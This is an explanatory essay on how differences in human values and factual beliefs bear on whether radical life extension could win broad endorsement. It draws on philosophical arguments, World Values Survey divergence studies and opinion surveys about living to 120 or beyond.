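# Differences in human values and whether a transformative technology could be widely endorsed

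## What it would mean for most people to endorse a technology

People differ in religion, culture and what they want from their lives. When a technology would change human life as a whole, a change that one person welcomes can take away something that another lives for. Two such technologies are radical life extension, which means slowing or reversing ageing so that people live to 120 or far beyond, and superintelligence, which means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Whether most people could endorse either one depends on what people want, which is an empirical question, and on what "endorse" and "most" mean.

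Life extension is the easier example to start with because it acts on one body at a time. As the philosopher John K. Davis points out in *New Methuselahs* (2018), researchers have slowed ageing in yeast, mice and fruit flies, but nobody can yet slow it in humans. Imagine that a clinic offers a safe, cheap injection that halts ageing at thirty. People who take it can still die from accidents and infections. Three invented people are deciding whether to take it.

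Agnes is a devout Catholic who expects to meet God after death. She worries that believers may mistake more of this life for the different kind of life they hope for. The Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity's *Beyond Therapy*, a commentary on a US government report of the same name, raises the same worry.

Tomas has no religion and likes being alive. When friends ask whether he would be bored after three centuries, he borrows an answer from Davis's interview with LEVITY (2024), a podcast and newsletter about ending ageing. Davis said that nobody who is enjoying a music festival at one in the afternoon goes home for fear of being bored at nine.

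Henry wants ordinary life to go on, with childhood, work, children and old age in roughly the proportions his parents knew. Davis thinks that turning down a working treatment is a kind of suicide, because it resembles disconnecting oneself from life support. In a review of *New Methuselahs*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar takes Henry's side, replying that Davis himself does not count most people who neglect their health as suicides, even though they foreseeably shorten their lives. Henry prefers a kind of life that happens to be shorter, and Agar thinks this can be rational if Henry values that kind of life enough. Agar does not expect the preference to appeal to everyone, just as he would not expect tourists to love the places that locals cherish.

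### Values, wishes and factual beliefs

Agnes, Tomas and Henry want different things, but they may still have the same values. A value is something a person considers important in general, such as family, freedom or obedience to God. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) stresses that values apply across situations, which distinguishes them from attitudes to a particular act or object. In an example from the European Social Survey (2023), obedience may matter to someone at work, at school, in sport and among strangers. A wish is narrower than a value. Tomas wishes for the injection, but if it turned out to cause blindness, he would stop wanting it without changing his values. A factual belief is a view about how things are or what will happen, for example that the injection works or that the soul survives death.

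What people want depends on both their values and their factual beliefs, so a difference in either can lead them to want conflicting things. *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism* (Rachels and Rachels, 2019) describes a society whose members will not eat cows even when food is short. They believe that human souls pass into animals after death, especially into cows, so a cow could be someone's grandmother. People who eat beef also think it is wrong to eat one's grandmother, but they don't believe a cow could be her.

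Disputes over long life often have the same form. In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, worried that people who did not feel their own decline approaching would want fewer children. It also feared that vigorous elders would stay in charge of firms and councils for decades, blocking the young and slowing innovation. Davis forecasts a wiser, better educated and less violent society. Both sides care about the next generation and about a society that can still renew itself, but they disagree at least partly about what longer lives would do. The Council itself called the link between awareness of death and devotion to children an empirical question, and some of its members doubted the link. Evidence on that question could move Henry or Tomas towards the other's position without either man giving up a value.

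Charles Stevenson, a twentieth-century American philosopher, distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, and in attitude when their desires or plans cannot all be satisfied. For example, John's mother does not want him to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees that it is dangerous but wants to play anyway, so better injury statistics will not end the argument. Most real disputes mix the two kinds. A union and a company arguing over wages may disagree about the cost of living and the company's profits, and they may well keep arguing after they settle both figures. We can find out which kind of disagreement a technology has caused by imagining that the parties agree about all its effects and asking whether they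 would still be opposed.

Davis has a thought experiment that comes close to doing this for Agnes and Tomas. God meets a person at the moment of death and offers either an afterlife, which the person may leave at any time, or more life on earth without ageing. The person can no longer doubt that the afterlife exists. Davis thinks many people would choose to go on living. If Agnes still chooses heaven and Tomas still chooses earth, they differ in their values as well as in their beliefs about death. Many believers probably would choose heaven, because they hope for God's company and extra years on earth would not provide it.

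So the cow case may not be typical. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, criticises the popular view that many false moral beliefs come from ignorance of non-moral facts. Schwartz's theory also implies that people who know all the same facts can still disagree, because they rank their values differently. He holds that people everywhere feel a conflict between openness to change, which includes independence and stimulation, and conservation, which includes security, conformity and tradition. Tomas and Henry might both care about novelty and tradition, agree on everything the injection would do, and still disagree about which value should take priority.

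### Endorsement now, afterwards and on reflection

Agnes, Tomas and Henry are judging the injection before anyone has lived with it, so any approval they gave would be *present endorsement*. *Retrospective endorsement* is approval by people who have lived with a technology, which may have changed them. *Reflective endorsement* is the approval people would give if they were better informed and had thought the matter through. A technology can have one of these kinds of endorsement and lack another.

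The philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) shows in *Becoming a Vampire* how the first two can differ. In Paul's example, you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends, whose lives and interests were once like yours, have all become vampires and say they would never go back. They cannot explain why to a human, because only a vampire knows what it is like. Paul finds two difficulties with this choice. You cannot compare your present life with one you have no way to imagine, and your friends' testimony is suspect because they now judge with the preferences of vampires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defines such experiences as those that teach a person something only the experience could teach and change the person's core preferences or goals.

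Retrospective approval is therefore hard to interpret. People who have made the change know something that others do not, which is a reason to listen to them. But if all vampires praised being a vampire, that could be because it is wonderful or only because the bite makes people fond of it.

The President's Council on Bioethics noted that American life expectancy at birth rose from 48 to 78 years in the century after 1900, and that a critic in 1900 could have raised some of the Council's own worries about the rise. Looking back, the Council would not reverse the rise, but it also refused to treat it as a precedent for slowing ageing. It argued that the earlier gains came from preventing premature deaths and let more people reach ages that some had always reached, while slowed ageing would carry people past the longest lives on record. This difference is real, but the members may still have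 been content with 78 years partly because they had grown up expecting them.

Reflective endorsement can overturn either of the other verdicts. Henry may be refusing the injection because he pictures sixty extra years in a nursing home. Once he learns that it keeps people at thirty, he might accept it on reflection. People two centuries into treatment might praise it without ever having seen a town full of children, but reconsider if they knew what one was like.

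Nobody can observe this third kind of approval. Someone has to work out what the better-informed person would say, and philosophers disagree about how to do this, which they call idealisation. Paul's argument adds another difficulty. If people can learn what a very long life is like only by living one, no amount of reading will fully inform Henry beforehand. Paul advises deciding such cases by asking whether one wants to discover who one will become. Henry can answer that question today, and he may well say no.

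### Majorities, vetoes and other people's lives

"Most people" also needs defining. *Majority approval* means that more than half are in favour, even if everyone else loses heavily. *Unanimity* means that everyone is in favour, which gives each person a veto, however slight their objection. The standard that an outcome *leaves nobody worse off* compares each person's situation with what it would have been without the technology. It does not depend on a vote, and it can be met even if some people are indifferent. Economists usually work with a related idea, the Pareto principle. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, states that if each individual prefers one state of affairs to another, social welfare is higher in the first.

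Some matters seem unsuited to a vote. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen gives the example of a person who wants pink walls. On the liberal view he describes, society should allow them even if most of the community would prefer white ones. The neighbours have a *preference about others*, meaning a wish about how other people live rather than about one's own life.

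An invented population of 100 people shows how much such preferences can matter. When a life-extending treatment becomes available, 40 people want it, 45 decline it for themselves but do not mind if others use it, and 15 want nobody to have it. How many people get what they want depends on the terms on which the treatment is introduced.

| | The 40 who want it | The 45 who decline it | The 15 who want nobody to have it | People who get what they want |
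|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person may take it or refuse it | Yes | Yes | No | 85 |
| The law bans it | No | Yes | Yes | 60 |
| Refusing it is impractical | Yes | No | No | 40 |

If a pollster asked these people "Do you want this treatment?", 60 would say no, and the pollster might report that the public rejects it. Yet 85 of the 100 would be satisfied if the treatment were optional. The other 15 would veto even that, so optional treatment fails the test of unanimity. Whether it leaves anybody worse off depends on how one counts those 15. Nothing has happened to their own bodies, but they have to live among people who do something they oppose.

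The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would not count their objection. According to BLTC Research's short article *Preference*, Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. He held that equal respect for individuals requires society to count only personal preferences, because otherwise some people's interests count twice. If the fifteen's disapproval counts, Tomas can lose the injection even though nobody else needs it. If only personal preferences count, the optional treatment satisfies all 100 people, since everyone who wants it gets it and everyone else goes without.

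Sen's paper shows that when people care how others live, leaving everyone free to make their own choices can produce an outcome that everyone likes less than some alternative. In his example, a prude and a libertine have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* between them. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose the libertine to it. The libertine would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy it even more if the prude had to. If each man decides only about his own reading, the libertine reads the book and the prude does not, although both would have preferred that the prude read it instead.

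Dworkin's rule would remove the puzzle, but it works better for books and walls than for ageing. The President's Council on Bioethics argued that slowed ageing might prove a "Tragedy of the Commons", in which individuals seek a gain that their combined choices cancel. The Council calculated that if people lived to about 150, a child might know a great-great-great-great-grandparent, but would have as many as 64 of them, and perhaps few siblings or cousins. If Henry is one of the fifteen, he may have no interest in controlling what Tomas does, and may object because he does not want to raise a family in that world. That wish is about his own life as much as other people's.

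### When refusing becomes impractical

The situation in the bottom row of the table could arise without a law forcing anyone to take the treatment. Employers could plan for eighty-year careers, and pensions could start at 130. Someone who aged without the treatment would then have no pension at seventy and would be competing for work with ninety-year-olds who had the bodies of thirty-year-olds. The Council expected effects on hiring, promotion and retirement if the treatment became the norm. Davis also expects social pressure. He told LEVITY that turning down life extension will in time resemble choosing lifelong celibacy, "an increasingly eccentric option".

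In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich called this process a *radical monopoly*: one type of product becomes the only way to meet a pressing need, and people can no longer meet it by their own means. He argued that cars had done this in Los Angeles by spreading the city out until walking and cycling were practically ruled out. Being able to choose a Ford over a Chevrolet did not restore the option of walking. Schools, he argued, did it more through discrimination against the unschooled than through truancy laws. Illich also listed life prolongation among the things that laws might impose, and he warned that protection against such laws would not be enough.

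Illich was a poor forecaster (he thought that feeding the hungry would worsen starvation by 1985), but his account of cars does not rest on a forecast. It also explains why individual choices may fail to stop the process. He wrote that many more people are against cars than are against driving them. Each driver thinks one more car hardly matters, but the city still fills with roads.

In the example of the 100 people, the number satisfied drops from 85 to 40 entirely because people lose a practical way to refuse, without any change in their values. The 45 who decline the treatment decide whether a ban passes, and their votes will depend on what they expect. If they trust that the treatment will stay optional, they have no reason to join the fifteen in voting for a ban, and it loses by 40 to 15. If they expect that refusing will make it hard to keep a job or a pension, a ban protects the lives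 they want to lead, and it wins by 60 to 40. Refusing a superintelligence might be harder still, since a person can decline an injection more easily than they can opt out of a world in which such a system operates.

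## The World Values Survey: are the world's values moving apart?

Disputes over a technology such as life extension might fade over generations if values around the world were growing more alike, but may get harder to settle if values are moving apart. To find out which is happening, researchers usually use the World Values Survey, an international programme that began interviewing people about their values in 1981.

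Local organisations interview at least 1,000 people per country about every five years, face to face where they can and by phone in remote areas, according to *Work Motivation*, a study that uses the data. Interviewers ask people to rate from 1 to 10 how far acts such as divorce or abortion can be justified. They also read out qualities that children might learn, such as obedience, responsibility and hard work, and let people choose up to five. Each round of interviews, known as a wave, uses a new sample, so the survey tracks changes in countries but cannot show whether any one person has changed their mind.

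### What theorists expected

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the survey to map countries along two dimensions. *Animal Welfare Certification Schemes in a Knowledge Society* describes both. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which put less weight on all of these. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security and go with low trust in outsiders, to self-expression values, which include gender equality, tolerance and a say in public decisions. The 2023 map sorts countries into eight groups, according to *Cultural values and digital gap*.

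Inglehart argued that economic development moves a society from obedience to the group towards self-expression. Welzel called values that put the individual's freedom first "emancipative". He proposed that wealth and security encourage these values and that they in turn support democracy.

Earlier theorists of modernisation went further and predicted that trade and industry would make countries alike. The psychologist Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, quotes Marx and Engels, who thought in the 1840s that national differences were "daily more and more vanishing". Francis Fukuyama argued in 1992 that countries would settle on liberal democracy and market economies, though he did not expect their cultures to merge. Neither did Inglehart, who thought societies were moving in a common direction on "parallel trajectories", which would leave the gaps between them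 about as wide as before.

Other writers doubted that societies were moving in a common direction. The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt wrote of "multiple modernities", the idea that societies adopt similar institutions and then shape them in their own ways. Talhelm gives the example of Japanese universities, which have laboratories, doctoral students and tenure like American ones, but more often hire their own graduates and pay by seniority. The political scientist Samuel Huntington predicted that old divisions of religion and civilisation would return after the Cold War, partly because contact with foreigners makes people more aware of how they differ.

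### Measuring the distance between countries

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested these predictions with the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They chose 40 questions about values asked in all seven waves, and converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1. For each question, they calculated each country's average and then the standard deviation of those averages, which measures how widely the countries are spread. If the standard deviation rises from wave to wave, countries are diverging on that question.

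The invented figures below show how the measure works for three countries and one question, whether divorce can be justified.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Later survey, if they converge | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Later survey, if they change in parallel | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Later survey, if they diverge | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

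In the bottom row, the spread has doubled even though no country has become less accepting of divorce. Countries can diverge in this sense just by changing at different speeds.

In the real data, Jackson and Medvedev found that 27 of the 40 items had diverged. Talhelm puts the rise in spread across all 40 items at 28%. The seven items that diverged most were the acceptability of homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion, and the importance of obedience in children. Between the first wave and the last, the spread rose by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for children's obedience. Items more closely tied to Welzel's contrast between emancipation and obedience tended to diverge faster (a correlation of 0.54). Jackson and Medvedev found no such reliable link for the contrast between sacred and secular values.

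Australia and Pakistan are an example. When first surveyed, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as a quality children should learn. In the latest surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. The two countries were already far apart on divorce, averaging 0.45 in Australia and 0.10 in Pakistan on the scale from 0 to 1, and the gap widened as those averages rose to 0.74 and 0.15.

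Few pairs of countries moved in opposite directions as clearly as these two did on obedience. Averaged by continent, answers to the seven questions became more emancipative in Europe, Oceania and both Americas, and stayed about the same in Asia and Africa. Much of the divergence therefore comes from rich Western countries moving away from places that changed little. Jackson and Medvedev found that wealth was linked to distinctive values in Europe, but found no significant link in Asia or Africa. This fits poorly with Inglehart's account, in which development should have a similar effect everywhere.

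Meanwhile, the values of neighbouring countries grew more alike. Jackson and Medvedev measured how well geographical closeness predicts similar values, and the strength of the link rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh. Wealth remained the strongest predictor, and countries with similar religions also had similar values. Talhelm describes the same pattern within Europe, where members of the European Union converged with one another between 1992 and 2011 and diverged from European countries outside it.

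### How much the trend can bear

Jackson and Medvedev's comparison of pairs of countries covers 11 countries in the first wave and 52 in the seventh, about forty years later. A more varied group would show a wider spread even if no country's values had changed, so they repeated the analysis on countries that had taken part at least three, four or five times, and found divergence in each group. The direction of the trend therefore looks secure, but the headline percentages are less secure because they compare the first wave with the last and probably partly reflect the countries that joined in between.

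Translation is another worry. *Normative modernization, social integration, and collective wellbeing*, a study of many countries over time, could not establish that its questions meant the same thing in culturally distant places. A poor translation could easily distort the gap between Australia and Pakistan in a given year, but it would not make the gap grow unless the wording or its meaning also changed.

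The divergence has also slowed. On the seven items that moved most, the spread grew clearly up to the fifth wave and then levelled off. Jackson and Medvedev also measured how far each of 33 countries with data from three successive decades stood from the median country. These distances were larger in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but did not differ significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s.

A levelling-off could mean that the gaps will last, or that every country is going through the same change and some started decades earlier. Suppose acceptance of divorce rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in one country and does the same in another thirty years later. The gap opens while the first country changes and closes when the second follows, so anyone who surveyed them halfway through would report divergence. Jackson and Medvedev allow for a similar lag in religion, suggesting that Saudi Arabia and Qatar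 may not have been rich long enough to become secular.

Hong Kong is a useful test because its income per head rose from about $25,000 to $50,000 between 2000 and 2020, as Canada's did. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Jackson and Medvedev count this as divergence because the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30. But both figures rose by about half, and Hong Kong ended close to where Canada had been twenty years before, which fits a delayed version of the same change quite well. Pakistan's growing attachment to obedience does not fit, and neither does the lack of movement across Asia and Africa as a whole, unless the delay is very long.

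Talhelm thinks the divergence is real and suggests that modernisation causes it. He argues that money and education give people the means to act on values they already had, so small differences between cultures grow larger. He cites the share of people in Hong Kong who want children to learn responsibility, which rose from 19% to 52% while the Canadian share fell from 53% to 47%. These trends run in opposite directions, but they narrowed the gap between the two places from 34 percentage points to 5.

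Talhelm's own test uses China, where growing rice required more cooperation between farmers than growing wheat. He compared each province's history of rice farming with a census index of collectivism based on divorce, living alone and three-generation households. The correlation was 0.18 in 1982, too weak to be statistically significant, and 0.38 in 2020, after income per head had grown about a hundredfold. With only about thirty provinces, part of that rise could be chance. The index is also an odd choice, because in his wider argument he expects money to push divorce and living alone in the same direction everywhere, and seeds to matter more for attitudes.

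Country averages also give everyone equal weight, but some people have far more say over new technology than others. In *World Value Drift*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson took the paper as mildly good news for the diversity of values, since the rest of the world was not following the West. He added that the world's elites are probably much closer to the Western trend and that other people tend to follow elites eventually. Hanson offers no data for this, and country averages cannot test it.

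### Disagreement inside countries

A country's average also doesn't show how much its people differ from one another. For example, two invented countries might average 0.4 and 0.6 on some question, with individuals in each typically differing from their country's average by 0.3. Then 10% of the variation among people would lie between the countries and 90% within them. If the averages moved to 0.3 and 0.7, the gap would double, but the share of variation between the countries would rise only to about 31%. The divergence Jackson and Medvedev found is therefore compatible with most disagreement being within countries.

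Most of the variation in people's values lies within countries. In *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025) calculated how much of the variation in answers came from differences between countries, using 243 questions put to 87,882 people in 59 countries during the survey's seventh wave. These differences made up 31% of the variation in answers about sexuality and 26% for religion, but 13% for economic questions and 9% for views of science and technology. People in all countries gave similar answers about the importance of family. Differences between countries did not outweigh those within them in any area of life. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, a study separate from the survey, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2016) found a similar result for economic questions. Patience, altruism, trust and attitudes to risk among 80,000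 people in 76 countries varied more within countries than between them.

Research on Schwartz's theory of values points the same way. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), Schwartz used 97 samples from 44 countries and distinguished ten types of value by the goals they serve. In his theory, openness conflicts with conservation, and concern for others conflicts with the pursuit of power and achievement. *The perception of family city and country values is often biased* (2018) describes this structure as almost universal, citing findings from more than 70 countries.

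Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, tested whether people who share the same structure of values also rank those values similarly across countries. They used three data sets covering about 169,000 people, the largest from the World Values Survey, and found more consensus than disagreement across countries. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence. Only conformity values seemed to be shared within a culture and to distinguish it from others. Obedience in children, one of the items on which Jackson and Medvedev found the most divergence, is close to conformity, so the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest.

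In *A New Way to Look at the Data*, Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018) measured how much the distributions of answers in different countries overlap. Yemenis, for example, trust science more than Americans do, and the difference is highly statistically significant, but the two distributions overlap by 80%. Across 60 countries and 22 measures of values and attitudes, the average overlap between two countries was 84%. People tend to underestimate the overlap when they see only averages. Participants who saw bar charts of two groups that overlapped by 80% guessed 65%.

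Some pairs of countries overlap far less than the average. On a group of personal and sexual questions that included abortion and homosexuality, Pakistan's answers overlapped by only 6% with those of the most liberal countries, the Netherlands and Sweden. Pakistanis gave an average of 1.63 out of 10 and the Dutch 6.69. Two countries can share most of their values and still have almost no overlap in their answers to the questions that a reproductive technology would raise.

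Countries can have a high overlap in values even when their people disagree. If half the people in each of two countries accept euthanasia and half reject it, the countries overlap completely, but two people picked at random have an even chance of disagreeing. When counting how many people would endorse a technology, it hardly matters which country its opponents live in.

Whether people disagree mainly between countries or within them affects what can be done about it. When the disagreement is between countries, each can make its own law and satisfy most of its citizens. Separate national laws don't solve the problem when people in every town disagree. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries whose citizens agree with one another tend to be further from the rest of the world in their values. They give Sweden and Norway as examples, along with China and Ghana, where people agree on a different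 set of values. India and South Africa are closer to the world average but more divided internally, so a national law on life extension would probably leave more people unhappy there than in Sweden. Disagreement within countries rose in some places and fell in others, with no general trend.

### From euthanasia and abortion to new technologies

Three of the seven most divergent items bear on technologies of life, death and reproduction. Answers about euthanasia and suicide show whether people think someone may choose when to die, and answers about abortion show something of how they regard an embryo, which matters for IVF. None of the three directly shows what people would think of an injection that stopped ageing. People who reject euthanasia because they believe God decides when a life ends may refuse the injection for the same reason, while those who reject euthanasia because they believe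 life is precious may want the injection.

The answers are also hard to interpret because interviewers ask whether an act can be justified, not whether the law should allow it. Someone who says euthanasia is never justifiable may want nobody to have it, or may only be ruling it out for themselves, like the 45 people in the earlier example who declined the treatment but did not mind if others used it. A growing gap between Western and other countries on these questions therefore need not mean a growing demand to control how other people live.

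The survey also records people's present values, formed with whatever information and time for thought they had. The gap between the Netherlands and Pakistan might close if everyone were better informed, or it might remain however much people learned. We cannot tell which from forty years of divergence, just as we could not have learned much about the far future from forty years of convergence on liberal values.

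Differences in values between more and less educated people may not show what people would think if they were better informed. Hanel and colleagues found that people with the least education rated the personal and sexual acts at 2.50 out of 10 on average, and those with university degrees at 3.94. But Jackson and Medvedev cite an analysis in which more educated people around the world were also culturally more similar to Americans. A degree may lead people to think harder about divorce and euthanasia, or it may mostly expose them to teachers and writers who already approve of both.

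## Radical life extension: who says they would want it

Pollsters have asked people directly about slowing ageing, which is a better guide to their views than their answers about euthanasia and abortion. The usual baseline is Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond*, for which interviewers telephoned 2,012 American adults in the spring of 2013. When asked whether they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120, 38% said yes and 56% said no. Yet 68% thought most other people would want the treatments. More thought the treatments would be bad for society (51%) than good (41%).

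Most respondents (54%) had never heard of the idea, so they were giving first impressions. Among them, 32% wanted the treatments, compared with 45% of people who had heard at least a little about them. Learning about life extension may make people keener, but people who already like the idea are also more likely to read about it.

Race made more difference than religion did. Among both Black and Hispanic respondents, 46% wanted the treatments, compared with 34% of white respondents. White evangelical Protestants were the least interested religious group, at 28%, and Black Protestants the most interested, at 47%. Among Catholics, 35% of white respondents and 46% of Hispanic respondents said yes. People with no religion were close to the national figure, at 39%.

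### The effect of guaranteeing good health

Pew's interviewers also asked how long people would like to live, before mentioning any treatment. The median answer was 90, and only 9% wanted to live past 100. According to the press release for Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond*, the questions were deliberately vague about how healthy people would be at 120. People who pictured forty years in a nursing home had good reason to refuse, even if they had nothing against long life itself. The article *Should we treat aging as a disease?* reports a suggestion that some of the worries Pew recorded came from imagining old age this way. In a survey covered in The Korea Daily's *Healthy Lifespan* (2026), 72% of adults preferred a shorter life in good health to a long one in poor health.

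Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, tested how much health affects how long people want to live. They asked 1,000 people whether they would like to live to 85, to 120, to 150 or indefinitely if they stayed young in mind and body, in mind only, or in body only. 80% chose 120 or more when both would stay young, while 65% chose 85 when only one would. Of the people who chose 85 in one of the partial scenarios, 70% switched to 120 or more when they could keep both.

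Accounts of this survey differ on how many people wanted unlimited life. Donner and colleagues report that 797 people chose a lifespan of 120 years or more, and that 53.1% of them wanted to live indefinitely. That is about 423 people, or 42% of the whole sample. *Bridging expectations and science* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the 53.1% without mentioning that it applies only to those 797, which makes it look as if most people surveyed wanted unlimited life.

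Yu and colleagues also wrongly describe the 65% who chose 85 as people without a guarantee of health. Donner and colleagues had promised them either mental or physical health, but not both, which may be worse than no guarantee. Someone might dread a sharp mind in a failing body, or a strong body with dementia, more than ordinary decline. Donner and colleagues then ran a second survey of 1,500 people that compared a guarantee of health with no guarantee. With the guarantee, 74% chose 120 or more, and without it 57% did, a difference of 17 percentage points. The first survey had suggested a difference of about 45.

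Even without a guarantee, a majority in the second survey wanted to reach 120, which is hard to reconcile with Pew's results. The answer options may partly explain the difference. Pew let people name any age, but the first of Donner's surveys offered nothing between 85 and 120, so a person who hoped for 100 had to round up or down.

Still, a promise of good health changed many people's answers, presumably without changing their values. They had disagreed with enthusiasts about what a long life would be like. The 20% who chose to live to 85 even with a young mind and body must have had some other objection.

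People also seem to distinguish a long life from an endless one. *Who Wants to Live Forever?*, an article from the advocacy group Lifespan.io, describes a survey in which Barnett and Helphrey (2021) asked roughly 900 American adults whether they would take a pill that let them live forever at their current age. The largest group said no, about a third said yes, and a quarter were unsure. The proportions were similar among students and people over 85, although the pill would have kept the two groups at very different ages.

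Barnett and Helphrey also asked people what age they would want to stay. According to Yu and colleagues, the average answer was 23 among the youngest group, 69 among people aged 60 to 84, and 77 among those over 85. Older people may have learned something about later life that students don't know, or they may just have grown used to being old. Either way, a student who stopped ageing at 23 would never reach the age that older people say they prefer.

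Interest in the United States does not seem to have risen sharply since 2013. National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (2026) reports that the 1,000 adults surveyed were more interested in growing old gracefully, and perhaps a little more slowly, than in reversing ageing.

### Does belief in an afterlife make people less interested?

Agnes, the Catholic in the earlier example, might refuse an injection against ageing because she expects something better after death. If many believers think as she does, religious people should be less interested in long life than other people. Researchers have found conflicting evidence on whether they are.

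Pew Research Center's *Views on Radical Life Extension, by Religious Affiliation, Beliefs and Practices* found that believing in God, praying often and believing in heaven made little difference to whether people wanted life-extending treatments. Among people who believed in life after death, 39% wanted the treatments, compared with 37% of people who did not believe in it. Believers in an afterlife were also slightly more likely to think longer lives would be good for society (43% to 37%).

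Psychologists who study students have found the opposite. Freethink's *Who wants to live forever?* describes a 2017 study in *Religion, Brain & Behavior* that found a "remarkably strong" link between belief in an afterlife and less favourable attitudes to life extension. *Slowing Down Time* (2016) surveyed students at a Christian university and found that those who were more willing to defer to God's will, or who expected a happier afterlife, had less desire for a longer life.

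Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Afterlife Beliefs, Life Extension and Gender*, explain such findings by the fear of death. Religion and medicine both offer a way to escape death, so a person who relies on one has less need of the other. They report that the link with religion is stronger after experimenters prompt people to think about dying. Among less religious people, thinking about death increased support for indefinite life extension, and this increase went together with weaker belief in an afterlife. Their new experiment adds little support. It found no difference between more and less religious students in how reading about life extension affected their thoughts of death, but with only 110 participants it could easily have missed one.

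Sociologists have since found that the effect of religion depends on race. Rice University's *Religion boosts interest in life extension for Black but not white Americans* describes a 2024 study in which Black Americans were more interested in life extension than white Americans, and their interest rose with their religiosity. Among white Americans, religiosity lowered interest, according to the study's abstract, quoted in Black Enterprise.

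Opposite effects in two groups can cancel out when a pollster combines the groups. The invented figures below show how this could happen among 1,000 people.

| | Religious people who want treatment | Non-religious people who want treatment |
|---|---|---|
| White respondents | 105 of 350 (30%) | 133 of 350 (38%) |
| Black respondents | 100 of 200 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Everyone | 205 of 550 (37%) | 173 of 450 (38%) |

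Religion lowers interest by 8 points in one group and raises it by 10 in the other, but the bottom row alone would suggest that it hardly matters. Opposite effects may have offset each other in a similar way in Pew's survey. Among white evangelicals, 22% of those who attended services weekly wanted the treatments, compared with 40% of those who attended less often. Among all respondents, the figures were 33% for weekly attenders and 36% for people who seldom or never attended.

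The conflict probably also arises partly because the studies asked different questions. Pew asked about living to 120 or more, and a believer can live to 120 and still go to heaven. The psychologists asked about indefinite life extension, which could mean never reaching heaven. *Engineering Eden* (2019), an article in a theology journal, presents the pursuit of literal immortality as an alternative to the eternal life that religions promise. If this explanation is right, the same believers should be fairly comfortable with living to 120 but much less comfortable with living forever. Researchers could test this by asking the same people both questions.

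The student samples are a further reason for caution. *Women Want the Heavens, Men Want the Earth* (Lifshin, Helm and colleagues) surveyed 5,000 undergraduates, but their average age was about 19. Lifshin accepted in an interview that older people or people from other cultures might respond differently (Dolan, 2020, *Why do men support life extension technologies more than women?*). He added that religiosity explained only a small part of why the women were less supportive than the men.

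It is less clear why religion should make Black Americans more interested. Jacqui Frost, the 2024 study's lead author, told Rice University that Black Americans' belief in the compatibility of science and religion seems to strengthen their support. Black and Hispanic respondents were also more likely to want extra years for the sake of others, such as to spend time with family or contribute to society, and some spoke of a divine purpose. Religion News Service's *Study shows minorities most likely to favor longer lives* (2013) mentions earlier research in which Black and Hispanic cancer patients were more likely than white patients to seek aggressive treatment at the end of life, and to consider religion very important. People who believe that God gives life may take this as a reason either to accept death when it comes or to try to live as long as possible.

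### Surveys outside the United States

Even with guaranteed health, very long lives had much less appeal in Singapore. Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications*, analysed a 2024 door-to-door survey of 2,003 adults. Interviewers asked people how long they would want to live if they could keep their best physical and mental health forever. About 65% chose an age between 60 and 90, and only about 8% wanted more than 120 years.

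The 8% is not quite comparable with the 80% in Donner's survey, because a Singaporean who wanted exactly 120 years belonged in the category below. But if 65% chose 90 or less, at most 35% wanted to reach 120, which is still less than half the American figure. Rosenthal and colleagues suspect a cultural difference, citing Lang and Rupprecht (2019), who found that people in Hong Kong and Taiwan wanted shorter lives than Germans and Americans. The wording could also matter, because Donner and colleagues promised youthfulness, whereas a seventy-year-old in Singapore might have taken "optimal" health to mean good health for a seventy-year-old.

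Rosenthal and colleagues also asked about taking existing drugs, such as the diabetes medicine metformin, to stay healthy. About a third of respondents were willing, and their willingness was unrelated to how long they wanted to live. It depended mostly on whether they thought the drugs would work. People may therefore end up living longer than they said they wanted to. Someone who hopes to die at 85 can still have good reason to take a pill that prevents a heart attack at 84, and to take another the following year.

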